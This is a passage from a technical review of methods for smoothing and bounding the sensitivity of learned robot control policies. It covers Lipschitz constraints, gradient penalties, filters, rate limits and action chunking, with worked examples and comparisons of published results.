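| Unconstrained | none | 738 | 20.1 | 18.7 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | 10 | 2.78 | −19.4 | – | – |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 21.3 |
| AOL | 10 | 2.95 | −16.9 | – | – |
| Cayley | 10 | 8.99 | 17.8 | 28.7 | 154 |
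| Sandwich | 10 | 6.90 | 19.5 | 35.0 | over 200 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 43.3 |

At a certified bound of 10, spectral normalisation produced policies that used just over a quarter of the permitted sensitivity and lost nearly every point. The guarantee was valid, but the method excluded policies that could play well. Tightness alone doesn't determine performance either. The Cayley policy came closer to its bound than the Sandwich policy but scored lower and tolerated less noise, which Barbara and colleagues attribute to the wider range of functions that Sandwich layers can represent.

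The benefit was also much larger against adversarial noise than against random noise. Beating the Sandwich policy with a bound of 10 took more than ten times as much adversarial noise as beating the unconstrained policy, but less than twice as much random noise. Ordinary sensor noise is closer to random noise, so the random-noise figure is probably the better guide for a machine that nobody is attacking.

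### Penalising the gradient

Gradient penalties encourage low sensitivity without guaranteeing it. *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion* (2024) introduced them for walking robots under the name Lipschitz-constrained policies, and presents them as a few lines of code that can replace smoothness rewards and low-pass filters. The penalty usually applies to the gradient of the log-probability of the chosen action:

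L = average of ‖∇ₒ log π(a | o)‖²

The gradient measures how quickly the probability of action a changes as the observation o changes. For a policy that draws its actions from a Gaussian distribution with a fixed standard deviation σ, the average over the drawn actions works out as

L = (sum of the squares of all the Jacobian's entries) / σ²

Xie and colleagues penalise this same quantity, but without dividing by σ². Dividing by σ² makes the penalty four times as strong if σ falls from 0.2 to 0.1, even though the mean action hasn't changed. If the algorithm adjusts its own exploration noise, the penalty's effective weight drifts during training, and the policy can also lower the penalty by exploring more.

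The training software evaluates the penalty only at sampled observations, so a steep region between them can escape it. The name "Lipschitz-constrained" is therefore generous. He and Nakamura (2026), in *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, make a similar criticism, that the soft constraint leaves the chosen Lipschitz constant without a clear physical meaning. They penalise only sensitivity above a budget, which can differ between directions and which they derive from a limit on the robot's stiffness. With a single budget K, their penalty is

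(max(‖J‖² − K², 0))²

If K is 2, a sensitivity of 1.5 incurs no penalty and a sensitivity of 3 incurs a penalty of (9 − 4)² = 25. The policy is penalized only for sensitivity above K, whereas an ordinary gradient penalty applies to any sensitivity. The penalty is still applied only at sampled states, so K is a target rather than a guaranteed limit.

Gradient penalties also need extra memory, because the software has to differentiate an expression that already contains a gradient. Training can involve thousands of parallel simulations, and an engineer with limited graphics memory may have to run fewer of them, which slows training. For this reason, *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) replaces the gradient penalty with spectral normalisation, which avoids the second differentiation.

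In Pong, spectral normalisation never produced a winning policy at a certified bound of 20 or less. An engineer who switches to it to save memory should therefore check that the bound leaves the policy sensitive enough for the task.

### LipsNet and LipsNet++

LipsNet, which Song and colleagues proposed in 2023, builds the limit into the network's output and learns how strict it should be. Christmann and colleagues give the formula as

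y = K(x) · f(x) / (‖∇f(x)‖ + ε)

Here f is an ordinary network, ‖∇f(x)‖ is the norm of its Jacobian at x, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A second network outputs K(x), the sensitivity allowed at that input, and a term in the loss keeps K(x) low. Dividing by the Jacobian's norm is meant to give the output a slope of 1, which K(x) then scales.

The formula gives a slope of exactly K(x) only where f is a straight line and K(x) is constant. Suppose K is 1 and f has one input, with f(x) = x up to x = 1 and f(x) = 2x − 1 beyond it. The output is close to 1/1 = 1 just below x = 1 and close to 1/2 = 0.5 just above it. Although f is continuous, dividing by its slope creates a jump in the output. A smoother activation function removes the jump, but the slope can still exceed K(x) wherever f curves. It is therefore safer to treat LipsNet as a method that encourages low sensitivity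 than as one that guarantees it.

LipsNet's benchmark results were uneven. Over nine training runs, it lowered the smoothness score of a four-legged robot following speed commands from 0.40 to 0.30, but raised a pendulum's from 0.77 to 0.94. Christmann and colleagues got more consistent results by combining LipsNet with the L2C2 penalty. They report 26.8% smoother control on average, with at most a 2.8% loss of return. These figures exclude two tasks on which results varied widely between methods. On one of them, the lunar lander, the combination lowered the return from 170 to −281.

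The 2025 successor, LipsNet++ by Song and colleagues, treats noisy readings and an over-sensitive policy separately. A filter layer first splits the observations into frequencies and multiplies them by a trained filter matrix, which keeps the useful frequencies and weakens those that are mostly noise. A controller layer then computes the action, and a penalty on the layer's Jacobian keeps its sensitivity low.

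The filter's attenuation and the controller's sensitivity multiply. Suppose noise makes an input oscillate with a size of 0.01, the filter lets through a tenth of it, and the controller has a sensitivity of 20. The action then moves by at most 0.01 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.02, compared with up to 0.2 without the filter. Because the filter lets slow changes through, the controller can stay sensitive to them, which the task may need, but the filter also offers no protection from slow errors such as sensor drift.

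Song and colleagues tested LipsNet++ on a small real vehicle as well as in simulation. *FlipNet*, which has the same two kinds of layer, justifies the Jacobian penalty with a proof that the Jacobian's norm approximates the Lipschitz constant. But the largest norm over a finite set of sampled states is only a lower bound on the true constant, so neither design comes with a certified upper bound.

### Using a bound to certify stability

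A known bound can limit the effect of noise. Under the right conditions, it can also be used to prove that the machine and the policy are stable together.

The small-gain theorem concerns two systems connected in a loop, such as a machine that turns commands into motion and a policy that turns motion into commands. Each system's gain is the largest ratio of its output signal's size to its input signal's size, both measured over all time. If the gains multiply to less than 1, a disturbance shrinks on every trip around the loop. With a product of 0.5, a disturbance of size 1 returns as at most 0.5, then 0.25, and so on, and the total never exceeds 2.

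A policy that outputs zero at zero has a gain no larger than its Lipschitz constant. Takase and colleagues therefore choose the layer norms δ₁, δ₂ and so on to satisfy

(δ₁ · δ₂ · ... ) · (gain of the machine) < 1

As an example, take a machine whose state x follows

next x = 0.5 · x + u

where u is the action. A steady push of 1 makes x settle at 2, and 2 is also this machine's gain. Any policy with a constant below 0.5 is then certifiably stable.

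The condition is very conservative. The best policy for this machine is u = −0.5x, which brings x to zero in one step, but it fails the test because 0.5 × 2 is exactly 1. The policy u = −x also works well, halving the error at every step. The theorem can't certify either policy because its condition doesn't depend on the sign of the action. Any Lipschitz bound that allows u = −0.5x also allows u = +0.5x, which cancels the machine's natural decay.

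To use the theorem, an engineer needs an upper limit on the machine's gain from commands to everything the policy observes, at every frequency. A flexible frame with a strong resonance can have a far higher gain at its resonant frequency than a slow test would reveal, and underestimating the gain invalidates the certificate. Fixed delays don't change the size of a signal, so they don't affect the product.

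The machine must also have a finite gain. Takase and colleagues point out that an inverted pendulum, linearised around its upright position, does not have one because it falls over by itself. A robot arm that takes velocity commands does not have one either if the policy observes its position, since even a tiny constant command keeps moving it further. An engineer can sometimes solve this by adding a conventional stabilising controller and treating the machine and that controller as one system.

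For cases where the small-gain condition is too strict, Takase and colleagues offer a second method. They use spectral normalisation during training, then test the finished policy against a linear model of the machine to find a region around the target from which the machine always returns. This guarantee is weaker than the small-gain condition's, because a large enough disturbance could push the machine out of the region, but the method allowed better performance in their simulations.

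Lipschitz bounds also help with another kind of certificate, the Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number that behaves like energy. If a controller makes this number fall everywhere except at the target, the machine settles there. Computers can check the rate of fall at only a finite number of points, but a Lipschitz bound extends each check to nearby states. If the rate is 0.3 at one point and has a Lipschitz constant of 10, it must be positive at every state less than 0.03 away. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses networks with a prescribed Lipschitz bound to learn such functions.

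### When a tighter bound guarantees failure

Some machines need a strong reaction to stay stable. Consider one whose state x grows by itself:

x' = 2x + u

Here x' is the rate of change of x. Without any action, a small error grows about sevenfold every second. Suppose the policy outputs zero at x = 0 and has a Lipschitz constant K below 2. When x is positive, the action can't be lower than −K · x, so

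x' ≥ 2x − K · x = (2 − K) · x

The right side is positive, so x keeps growing. The same argument with the signs reversed covers negative x, so no policy of this kind can stabilise the machine, however well it is trained.

The state diverges faster as the bound gets tighter. From a starting error of 0.01, x reaches at least 1.5 after ten seconds if K is 1.5, and at least 220 if K is 1. A policy that doesn't output zero at x = 0 only moves the balance point, and the state still diverges from the new one.

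With K = 3, the policy u = −3x is allowed. It gives x' = −x, and the error dies away. A higher constant has its own cost, however, because the loop tolerates less delay. For policies of the form u = −K · x acting on a reading that is τ seconds old, the loop is stable if K is above 2 and

τ < arccos(2/K) / √(K² − 4)

The delay limit is 0.38 seconds for K = 3 and 0.14 seconds for K = 10. Lowering the constant from 10 to 3 makes the loop much more tolerant of delay, but lowering it below 2 makes the machine unstable even with perfect, instant readings. In the pendulum experiments, robustness similarly improved as the bound fell, until a bound of 3 was too strict.

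An engineer can check for this before training by linearising the machine around the state it must hold and finding the weakest feedback that stabilises it. Near that state, K must be at least the sensitivity of that feedback, measured in the network's input and output units. If this minimum K multiplied by the expected sensor error is already too large a change in the action, a tighter Lipschitz bound can't solve the problem, and the machine needs better sensors or a different mechanical design.

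## Smoothing commands after the policy: filters, rate limits and action chunks

Penalties and Lipschitz bounds change the policy, so they require training. If a policy is already finished or too expensive to retrain, an engineer can instead smooth its commands before they reach the motors. A low-pass filter suits commands with a fast ripple that the task doesn't need. A rate limit suits an actuator that sudden jumps could damage, because it caps how fast the command can change, whatever the policy outputs. Robots that plan several actions at once need a way to join one plan to the next. All these methods act inside the control loop, so they can also destabilise it.

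### What a filter costs

The simplest low-pass filter moves the sent command u a fixed fraction α of the way towards the policy's latest action:

u_t = u_(t−1) + α · (a_t − u_(t−1))

The fraction sets the cut-off frequency f_c, at which the filter shrinks a wave to 71% of its size. At 500 actions a second, α = 0.12 gives a cut-off of about 10 Hz. For a wave of frequency f well below the control rate, the filter multiplies the size by 1/√(1 + (f/f_c)²) and adds a phase lag of

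arctan(f / f_c)

With a 10 Hz cut-off, a 5 Hz wave lags by arctan(0.5), or about 27 degrees. One cycle at 5 Hz lasts 200 milliseconds, so the delay is about 15 milliseconds.

A feedback loop corrects an error by pushing against it. If the total lag reaches 180 degrees, the push arrives half a cycle late and adds to the error. The crossover is the frequency at which a signal keeps its original size after one trip around the loop, and the phase margin is how much extra lag the loop can tolerate at that frequency before it oscillates. The table assumes a crossover at 5 Hz and a phase margin of 45 degrees.

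| Filter cut-off | Lag at 5 Hz | Margin left | Share of a 40 Hz ripple that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0° | 45° | 100% |
| 50 Hz | 6° | 39° | 78% |
| 20 Hz | 14° | 31° | 45% |
| 10 Hz | 27° | 18° | 24% |
| 5 Hz | 45° | 0° | 12% |

Lowering the cut-off from 10 Hz to 5 Hz halves the remaining ripple but uses up the rest of the phase margin. These figures are for a fixed crossover frequency. The filter also attenuates the 5 Hz signal, which usually lowers the crossover frequency slightly and restores a few degrees of phase margin.

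An engineer can measure a neural network controller's phase margin in simulation by adding delay until the machine oscillates steadily. If that takes 25 milliseconds of added delay and the oscillation is at 5 Hz, the margin is 360 × 5 × 0.025 = 45 degrees. This result holds only for small movements around one operating point, so the engineer needs to repeat the test at others.

### Adding a filter to a finished policy

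Mysore and colleagues tuned several filters on a conventional controller so that it settled quickly without overshooting, then tried them on a well-trained network in their toy problem. On the network, a median filter and an exponential moving average (the filter above) caused minor overshoot and oscillation. A finite impulse response filter, which outputs a weighted sum of a fixed number of recent actions, caused a total loss of control.

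Their explanation is that the network had learned how the unfiltered system responds and overcompensated when the filter changed that response. The filter's memory makes this worse because the policy doesn't receive it as an input. The same observation and action can lead to different results, depending on what the filter has stored.

Simple arithmetic suggests that even the ideal policy, whose action equals the error, would have had trouble. With α = 0.5 and a starting error of 0.3, the errors run

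0.3, 0.15, 0, −0.075, −0.075, −0.0375, 0, ...

so the policy overshoots by a quarter of the original distance and then settles. If the filter instead sends the plain average of the last four actions, the oscillation still dies out. With the last five, it slowly grows. This policy already failed to settle with a one-step delay, so a filter tuned on a gentler controller may be far too slow for it.

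This result shows that an engineer has to test the filter together with the policy that will use it, but it came from a toy problem and doesn't prove that filters always fail on learned controllers.

### Training with the filter in place

The obvious remedy is to put the filter into the simulator and also give the policy the filter's memory as input. For a first-order filter, that memory is one number per motor, the last command sent. Ibarz and colleagues handled delay similarly, by adding recent observations and actions to the policy's input. They found this simpler than using a network with its own memory, and equally effective.

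In preliminary tests by Mysore and colleagues, training with a filter could fail completely when the policy's input didn't include the history. With the history, they had some success on simple tasks but not on their drone. They suspect this was because the drone's dynamics are more complex, and warn that the longer input makes the problem harder to learn.

A policy that receives the filter's memory can also learn to cancel the filter. In the toy problem with α = 0.5, the action a = 2e − u, where e is the error and u is the last sent command, makes the filter send exactly e. From an error of 0.3, the policy outputs 0.6, −0.3 and 0, while the sent commands are 0.3, 0 and 0. The filter smooths nothing, and the raw output is rougher than before. Training therefore needs a penalty on changes in the sent command, unless limits on the raw action prevent the policy from cancelling the filter.

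### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how far the sent command can move in one step:

u_t = u_(t−1) + (a_t − u_(t−1), clipped to between −r and r)

A rate limit passes small, slow commands through unchanged and without lag, which is its main advantage over a filter. This also makes it hard to test, because the lag appears only when the commands become large.

A wave of amplitude A and frequency f changes at up to 2πfA per second. Once that is about twice the permitted rate R, the sent command becomes a triangle wave that rises and falls at the maximum rate. Its lag is

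arccos(R / (4 · f · A))

Take commands between −1 and 1, a limit of 6.3 units a second, and the same loop as before.

| Swing at 5 Hz | Fastest change requested (per second) | Lag added | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 | 3.1 | 0° | 45° |
| ±0.2 | 6.3 | 0° | 45° |
| ±0.4 | 12.6 | 38° | 7° |
| ±0.8 | 25.1 | 67° | none |

A test with gentle commands would measure the full 45 degrees. The limiter also reduces the largest swing from ±0.8 to ±0.31, which is itself dangerous for a machine that needs a strong reaction to stay upright, such as the unstable example in the previous section.

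A rate limit adds the most lag to a bang-bang policy, which is also where it seems most useful. The lag is 90 degrees if the policy keeps switching before the limited command reaches its target. The limit also slows emergency reactions. At 6.3 units a second, a reversal from −1 to 1 takes 0.32 seconds, during which the racing drone travels about nine metres at top speed.

### Rate limits in aviation

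Fighter aircraft provide the best-known evidence that rate limits can be dangerous. Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson (1996), of Saab Military Aircraft, discuss the Gripen, an aerodynamically unstable fighter that relies on automatic control. Such an aircraft typically has a phase margin of 45 degrees. Its software limits the rate of the commands so that the hydraulic actuators don't reach their own limits. When this limiter saturates, it adds lag, which drastically reduces the phase margin and raises the risk of pilot-induced oscillation.

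In a pilot-induced oscillation, the pilot's corrections take effect too late and sustain the motion the pilot is trying to stop. Rate limiting can make the oscillation grow. When the aircraft responds late, the pilot is tempted to make a larger correction. That correction requires a faster change, so the limiter adds more lag.

*Pilot-Induced Oscillations*, a short history by the specialist firm Systems Technology, lists the Gripen and the YF-22, the F-22 prototype, among several severe cases in the early 1990s that involved actuator rate limiting. Aircraft of both types crashed. In the Gripen's 1993 crash, heavy simultaneous pitch and roll demands overloaded the control surfaces on its wings.

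These accidents don't prove that the limits started the oscillations. Mitchell, Kish and Seo note in *A flight investigation of pilot-induced oscillation due to rate limiting* that many of the aircraft seem to have been prone to oscillation before they reached a rate limit, and that experimental data on the cause were lacking. Rate limiting may have turned a poor control loop into an uncontrollable one. That is still a serious warning for learned controllers, because a policy takes the pilot's place in the loop and a rate limit adds the same lag.

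Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson kept the limiter and added feedback around it to compensate for its phase shift. An engineer can train a learned controller with the limiter in the simulator and give the controller the last sent command as an input. Tests should include the largest disturbances expected in use, and the log should record how often the limiter is active.

### Limiting the change during training

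*Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* makes the rate limit part of training. During a simulated flight, its controller learns to make an air vehicle follow a commanded angle of attack, the angle between the vehicle and the oncoming air. One network chooses a pitch rate, and another moves the control surface to achieve it.

Training minimises the tracking error while trying to keep the predicted change between successive commands below a threshold. The weight λ of the smoothness penalty adjusts itself:

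new λ = max(0, λ + η · (g − ε))

Here g measures the predicted change, ε is its threshold, and η sets how fast the weight adapts. The penalty grows while the predicted change exceeds the threshold and shrinks when it doesn't. The engineer can therefore set a limit in physical units, here 0.01 degrees of surface movement per step, instead of guessing an abstract weight as the other penalties require.

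Unlike a rate limiter, this method doesn't guarantee that commands stay within the limit. The networks' commands briefly exceeded it when the tracking error crossed zero, although the surface's movement stayed within it.

η also has to be tuned. The paper compares three values for the surface network that differ by only about 2%. When the simulated aerodynamics varied by up to 30%, their average tracking errors were 0.15, 0.28 and 0.05 degrees. The value that gave the smoothest surface commands had the largest error because the controller responded too slowly.

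The paper also placed a low-pass filter between the two networks during training. With the roughest of the three settings, the average change in surface command had been 0.60 degrees per step, about as fast as the surface could move. The filter cut this to 0.0024 degrees per step and reduced the tracking error from 0.15 to 0.08 degrees. But the filter's lag and added dynamics caused some oscillation after sudden changes of target.

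This design avoids giving the networks the filter's memory as an input. The surface network receives the filtered pitch rate as an outside command, and each network trains on its own model of the vehicle. A single network controlling everything lacks this separation. The simulation also had perfect sensors, so it is unclear whether the method would work on a real aircraft.

### Joining action chunks

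Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded demonstrations. The largest such policies for robots are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They have billions of parameters and can't compute a new action at every control step. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025), one of these models took 76 milliseconds per prediction on a robot that needed an action every 20 milliseconds.

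The model predicts an action chunk of 50 actions, or one second of movement, and the robot executes part of it before switching to the next chunk. Switching can produce a violent jump even if each chunk is smooth, because the two chunks may follow different plans, such as passing above an obstacle and passing below it.

The robot can avoid the jump by stopping while the model computes. This is reasonable for an arm that can hold its position, but not for a drone or a balancing robot, which can't stop and wait. Even for an arm, stopping slows the work and produces visible pauses.

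**Temporal ensembling** averages the actions that several overlapping chunks predict for the same moment. If three chunks predict 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58, the robot receives 0.54. This reduces small random disagreements, but the average reacts late, as a filter does, because the older predictions use older observations. The chunks also need to agree on a plan, since averaging two conflicting plans may produce an action that fits neither.

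In Black and colleagues' simulated tests, averaging did poorly even without delay. When they added 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay on a real two-armed robot, two versions of the method oscillated so strongly that they triggered the robot's protective stop. The test doesn't separate the effects of late reactions and conflicting plans. Averaging may still be useful when the predictions are fresh. *Acting While Understanding* (2026) keeps a weighting rule of this kind, but its action module makes a new chunk at every control step from the robot's current state.

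### Real-time chunking

Black and colleagues propose real-time chunking, which makes each new chunk continue the old one. Suppose a chunk has 16 actions and predicting a new one takes 4 steps. The robot will execute the next 4 actions of the old chunk during the prediction, so the method treats them as fixed and generates the rest of the new chunk to fit them. This resembles inpainting, in which an image model fills in a missing part of a picture.

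The method works with models that start from random numbers and turn them into a chunk over a few steps. At each step, the software does the following:

1. It estimates what the finished chunk will look like.
2. It measures how far that estimate is from the remaining actions of the old chunk.
3. It calculates, by backpropagation through the network, how to change the unfinished chunk to reduce the difference, and adds a limited correction in that direction.

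The measured difference gives more weight to actions in the near future. In the example, the 4 fixed actions have a weight of 1. The next 7 are also in the old chunk, but the robot can still change them, so their weights fall from 0.71 to 0.01. The last 5 are new and have a weight of 0. Using only the fixed actions worked somewhat worse, especially at short delays, because they had too little influence to prevent a change of plan.

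On six real tasks, including folding laundry and lighting a candle with a match, real-time chunking completed work at the same rate with or without 200 milliseconds of added delay. The robot that stopped to compute slowed steadily as the delay grew. The comparison covered 480 trials, but only ten for each combination of task, method and delay. Real-time chunking's corrections also lengthened each prediction from 76 to 97 milliseconds.

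*Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) removes that extra computation by simulating delay during training. The model receives the first few actions of a demonstrated chunk and learns to produce the rest. This is close to training with a filter and its memory, since the policy receives the commands it can no longer change. In simulation, the new version did better than the original at delays of two steps or more. On real box-building and espresso-making tasks, it performed about as well and cut the total delay from 135 to 108 milliseconds.

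The training-time version of real-time chunking uses only the fixed actions, without the gradually falling weights. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) adds back a softer transition. *Reactive Real-Time Flow Policies via Asynchronous Distribution Alignment* (2026) reports that real-time chunking can also produce a narrower range of actions than the underlying model would.

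### Smooth but out of date

An action chunk that joins smoothly to the previous one can still be wrong, because the model computed it from an old observation. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) points out that neither version of real-time chunking explicitly corrects for changes in the robot's state during the computation.

The delay can matter a great deal near people. Suppose a new prediction starts every 25 steps and takes 6 steps to compute. If someone reaches into the robot's path just after the camera takes the image for one prediction, the robot may not react for 31 steps, or 0.62 seconds at 50 actions a second. A robot hand moving at half a metre per second covers 31 centimetres in that time, and its movement may be smooth throughout. Starting predictions more often shortens the wait. *React When You Need To* (2026) proposes starting them in response to events, whereas earlier methods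 typically ran them continuously or at a fixed rate.

Several newer methods try to make the actions less out of date. VLASH calculates where the robot will be when the new chunk starts and gives the model that state. A2C2 adds a small network that corrects every action using the latest observation. *FutureRTC* (2026) predicts both the future robot state and the future observation.

*Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) compared four methods on 40 simulated robot-arm tasks. The ranges cover versions trained for different delays. At 50 actions a second, 20 steps take 0.4 seconds.

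| Method | Success without delay | Success with a 20-step delay |
|---|---|---|
| Switch as soon as the chunk is ready | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking | 75% | 20% |
| Training-time real-time chunking | 57–60% | 25–33% |
| VLASH | 57–61% | 49–56% |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

The VLASH figures are an upper bound, because the test gave VLASH true future states that a real robot wouldn't have. The test may also have put real-time chunking at a disadvantage, because it executed all 50 actions in each chunk. Under the method's original definition, that leaves no overlap for joining one chunk to the next.

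The results still suggest that continuity alone isn't enough when delays are long. Real-time chunking did best in this test at short delays, and a model running on a good local graphics card may be only one step late. A slow cloud connection can make it 13 steps late, in which case a method that uses fresh observations is the better choice.

Agouzoul measured success but did not measure smoothness. The correcting network in A2C2 acts at every control step, so it can react to sensor noise as an ordinary policy does. An engineer who adds such a network should log its corrections separately and test them for jitter.

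## Choosing how much smoothing the task can bear

Every smoothing method has a strength setting, such as a penalty weight, a Lipschitz bound or a filter's cut-off. Raising it a little can improve task performance as well as smoothness. When Kwak and Hwang used their ASAP penalty on a simulated arm that had to reach a point, the smoothness score (lower is smoother) fell by 31% and the average distance from the target fell from 0.90 to 0.62 centimetres.

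Too much smoothing removes reactions that the task needs. *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (2025) reports that on a furniture-assembly task, raising the weight of its penalty made the motion steadily smoother, while the success rate rose and then fell. Smoothness was measured by the hand's average speed and acceleration, so some of the improvement may just be slower motion. The smoothness score alone can't identify the best weight, because it keeps improving after the success rate starts to fall.

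### Sweeping the strength

The remedy is to train at several strengths and plot what each one costs:

1. Write down the lowest acceptable task success and the worst acceptable result in each emergency test, such as the distance needed to stop or the height lost after a push.
2. Train policies without smoothing and at strengths that rise by a constant factor, such as 3, with several training runs at each.
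3. Test every policy on the ordinary task and on the emergencies, at the highest speed the machine will use.
4. Plot task success and emergency performance beside smoothness, and choose a setting before either of them falls.
5. Repeat the tests on hardware for the chosen setting and its neighbours.

The emergency tests matter because ordinary operation may hardly ever require a sharp reaction. Suppose a sweep gave these invented results:

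| Penalty weight | Smoothness score | Task success | Longest emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 91% | 0.11 m |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 96% | 0.12 m |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 97% | 0.15 m |
| 1 | 0.4 | 96% | 0.24 m |
| 3 | 0.3 | 71% | 0.32 m |

A weight of 1 looks best for smoothness and task success. But if the robot has to stop within 0.20 metres, the highest acceptable weight in the table is 0.3.

The first sweep of the smoothness penalty's weight should cover a wide range. *Autonomous Aerial Manipulation via Contextual Contrastive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried weights of 0.02, 0.2 and 2.0 for a drone that has to hook an object. At the two larger weights, the penalty outweighed the task reward and prevented learning, and even at 0.02 training became unstable in its later stages. A version of the penalty that acts only past a threshold gave similar results at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. That is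 encouraging, but those weights span only a factor of 3, compared with 100 in the earlier test.

Some tasks also need back-and-forth motion, so zero is the wrong target for the smoothness measure. A robot arm that lifts a hammer and strikes a block has to reverse several joints. *Prism-GRPO* (2026) counts reversals, subtracts the median count among successful runs, and penalizes the policy only for the excess.

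Simulation can mislead an engineer about the best setting. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) tested several values of a different setting, how much the simulator randomly varies a racing drone's physical properties during training. For their smaller drone, controllers trained with no variation and with 10% variation each passed 46 gates in 12 seconds in simulation. The real drone passed 38 or 39 gates with 10% variation and only 5 to 7 with none.

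Crash rates may transfer even less well than speed. Bahnam and colleagues found that simulated lap times closely matched real ones, but simulated crash rates were less predictive because the simulator didn't model errors in the drone's vision. Hardware is therefore more important for emergency tests than for ordinary task tests, even if the obstacle is only a foam block.

### Seven ways of smoothing a Crazyflie

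Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy...*, compared seven smoothing methods on a real Crazyflie, a very small quadrotor. Their training framework, SimpleFlight, produces a policy that sends the drone a total thrust and three rotation rates 100 times a second. A conventional onboard controller converts these into motor commands.

The drone flew figures of eight with top speeds of 0.6, 1.6 and 2.5 metres per second. Chen and colleagues tuned each method separately. The table gives the average horizontal distance between the drone and its target position, in metres. Snap is the rate of change of jerk.

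| Method | Slow | Normal | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the difference between successive actions | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.051 |
| Penalty on the size of the action | 0.044 | 0.066 | 0.110 |
| Penalty on acceleration | 0.183 | 0.329 | failed |
| Penalty on jerk | 0.024 | 0.047 | failed |
| Penalty on snap | 0.026 | failed | failed |
| Clipping the action | 0.035 | 0.077 | 0.310 |
| Low-pass filter | failed | failed | failed |

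Penalising the difference between successive actions gave the lowest error at every speed. On the fast course, its error was less than half that of the next best method. The jerk penalty came second on the slow and normal courses but failed on the fast one. Testing only up to 1.6 metres per second would not have revealed this failure.

Clipping limits the size of an action but not how quickly it changes, so it removes strong commands, which the fast course needs, and still allows rapid switching within the limits. The lag that filters add could explain the low-pass filter's failure, but this failure is weaker evidence against filters in general, because Chen and colleagues don't say whether they trained the policy with the filter in place.

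They also tested a range of weights for the winning penalty. Too small a weight made flight unstable, and too large a one restricted agility, which increased the tracking error. They chose 0.4, on a scale where a weight of 1 makes smoothness count as much as the task. At 0.2, some of the fast flights failed, but the plot includes only the successful ones, so it overstates the drone's performance at that setting. A separate curve for the share of failed flights would avoid this.

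The study is good evidence about tracking, although it used a single policy, picked at random from three training runs. It didn't test sudden stops, pushes or obstacles, so a weight of 0.4 may still be too high for a drone that has to dodge. The penalty remains in use, for example in *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots* (Konstantaropoulos, Rehberg and colleagues, 2026), which trains one policy to fly drones of many shapes.

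A policy whose reward depends on its previous action should in theory receive that action as an input. But adding it made tracking slightly worse in simulations by Chen and colleagues, and Konstantaropoulos and colleagues leave it out. Policies with and without this input are therefore both worth training before starting the sweep.

### Penalties that spare the necessary jump

Two penalties can suppress the same jitter and still differ in how much they discourage an emergency reaction. Chen and colleagues reward each step with e^(−d), where d is the size of the change in action, so a change reduces the reward by 1 − e^(−d). Many other penalties use d². The table compares the total penalty for three patterns of a single command at 100 actions a second.

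| Pattern | d² | d | 1 − e^(−d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jump of 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| The same change in ten steps of 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| One second of jitter, 0.1 per step | 1 | 10 | 9.5 |

The squared penalty for a single jump equals that for a full second of jitter and is ten times that for a gradual change. The exponential penalty for the jitter is 15 times that for the jump, and the penalty for the jump is even smaller than that for the gradual change. This may partly explain why the SimpleFlight policy stayed agile, though Chen and colleagues didn't compare the two forms.

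A penalty that ignores changes below a threshold has the opposite bias, since it allows small jitter and penalizes jumps. Of the six racing networks that Bahnam and colleagues describe, only the two fastest had a penalty on changes in motor command, with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.3 of the full range. The networks differed in many other ways, so the penalty may not have made those two faster, but it didn't prevent winning laps.

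*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) tries to spare steering. Its robot arm has to move between pillars, and its penalty covers only the change in the action's size:

(‖a_t‖ − ‖a_(t−1)‖)²

The penalty is zero for a right-angle turn at constant speed, so the arm can swerve freely. It is also zero for a complete reversal at constant speed. An arm that shook back and forth at every step could therefore get a perfect score, so an engineer who uses this penalty needs a separate check for reversals.

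### Room to stop

A robot moves at 1 metre per second and can brake at 5 m/s². If the braking starts and ends instantly, the robot stops in 0.2 seconds and travels 0.10 metres.

With a limit on jerk, the braking has to build up gradually and fade out gradually. Write v for the speed, a for the strongest braking and j for the jerk limit. If the robot is fast enough to reach full braking, it needs

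T = v/a + a/j

seconds to stop. Its speed falls symmetrically from v to zero, so its average speed is v/2 and the stopping distance is v · T/2. With a jerk limit of 50 m/s³, T is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 seconds, and the distance is 0.15 metres.

With a jerk limit of 10 m/s³, the robot stops before it reaches full braking, because reaching it would require an initial speed of at least a²/j = 2.5 metres per second. The robot takes 2 · √(v/j), or 0.63 seconds, to stop and travels about 0.32 metres in that time.

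| Jerk limit | Stop from 1 m/s | Stop from 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 m | 0.40 m |
| 50 m/s³ | 0.15 m | 0.50 m |
| 10 m/s³ | 0.32 m | 0.89 m |

The formula can also be used to find the lowest jerk limit that lets the robot stop within a given distance. If the robot has 0.20 metres in which to stop from 1 metre per second, T can be at most 0.4 seconds, so the jerk limit must be at least 25 m/s³. If its sensors and computer take 0.05 seconds to react, the robot travels 0.05 metres before it starts to brake. That leaves 0.15 metres, which raises the lowest acceptable limit to about 44 m/s³.

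A training penalty sets no such limit, so the engineer has to measure the stopping distance instead of calculating it. A policy may brake hard despite the penalty if a crash reduces its reward enough, but only if training included situations that required hard braking.

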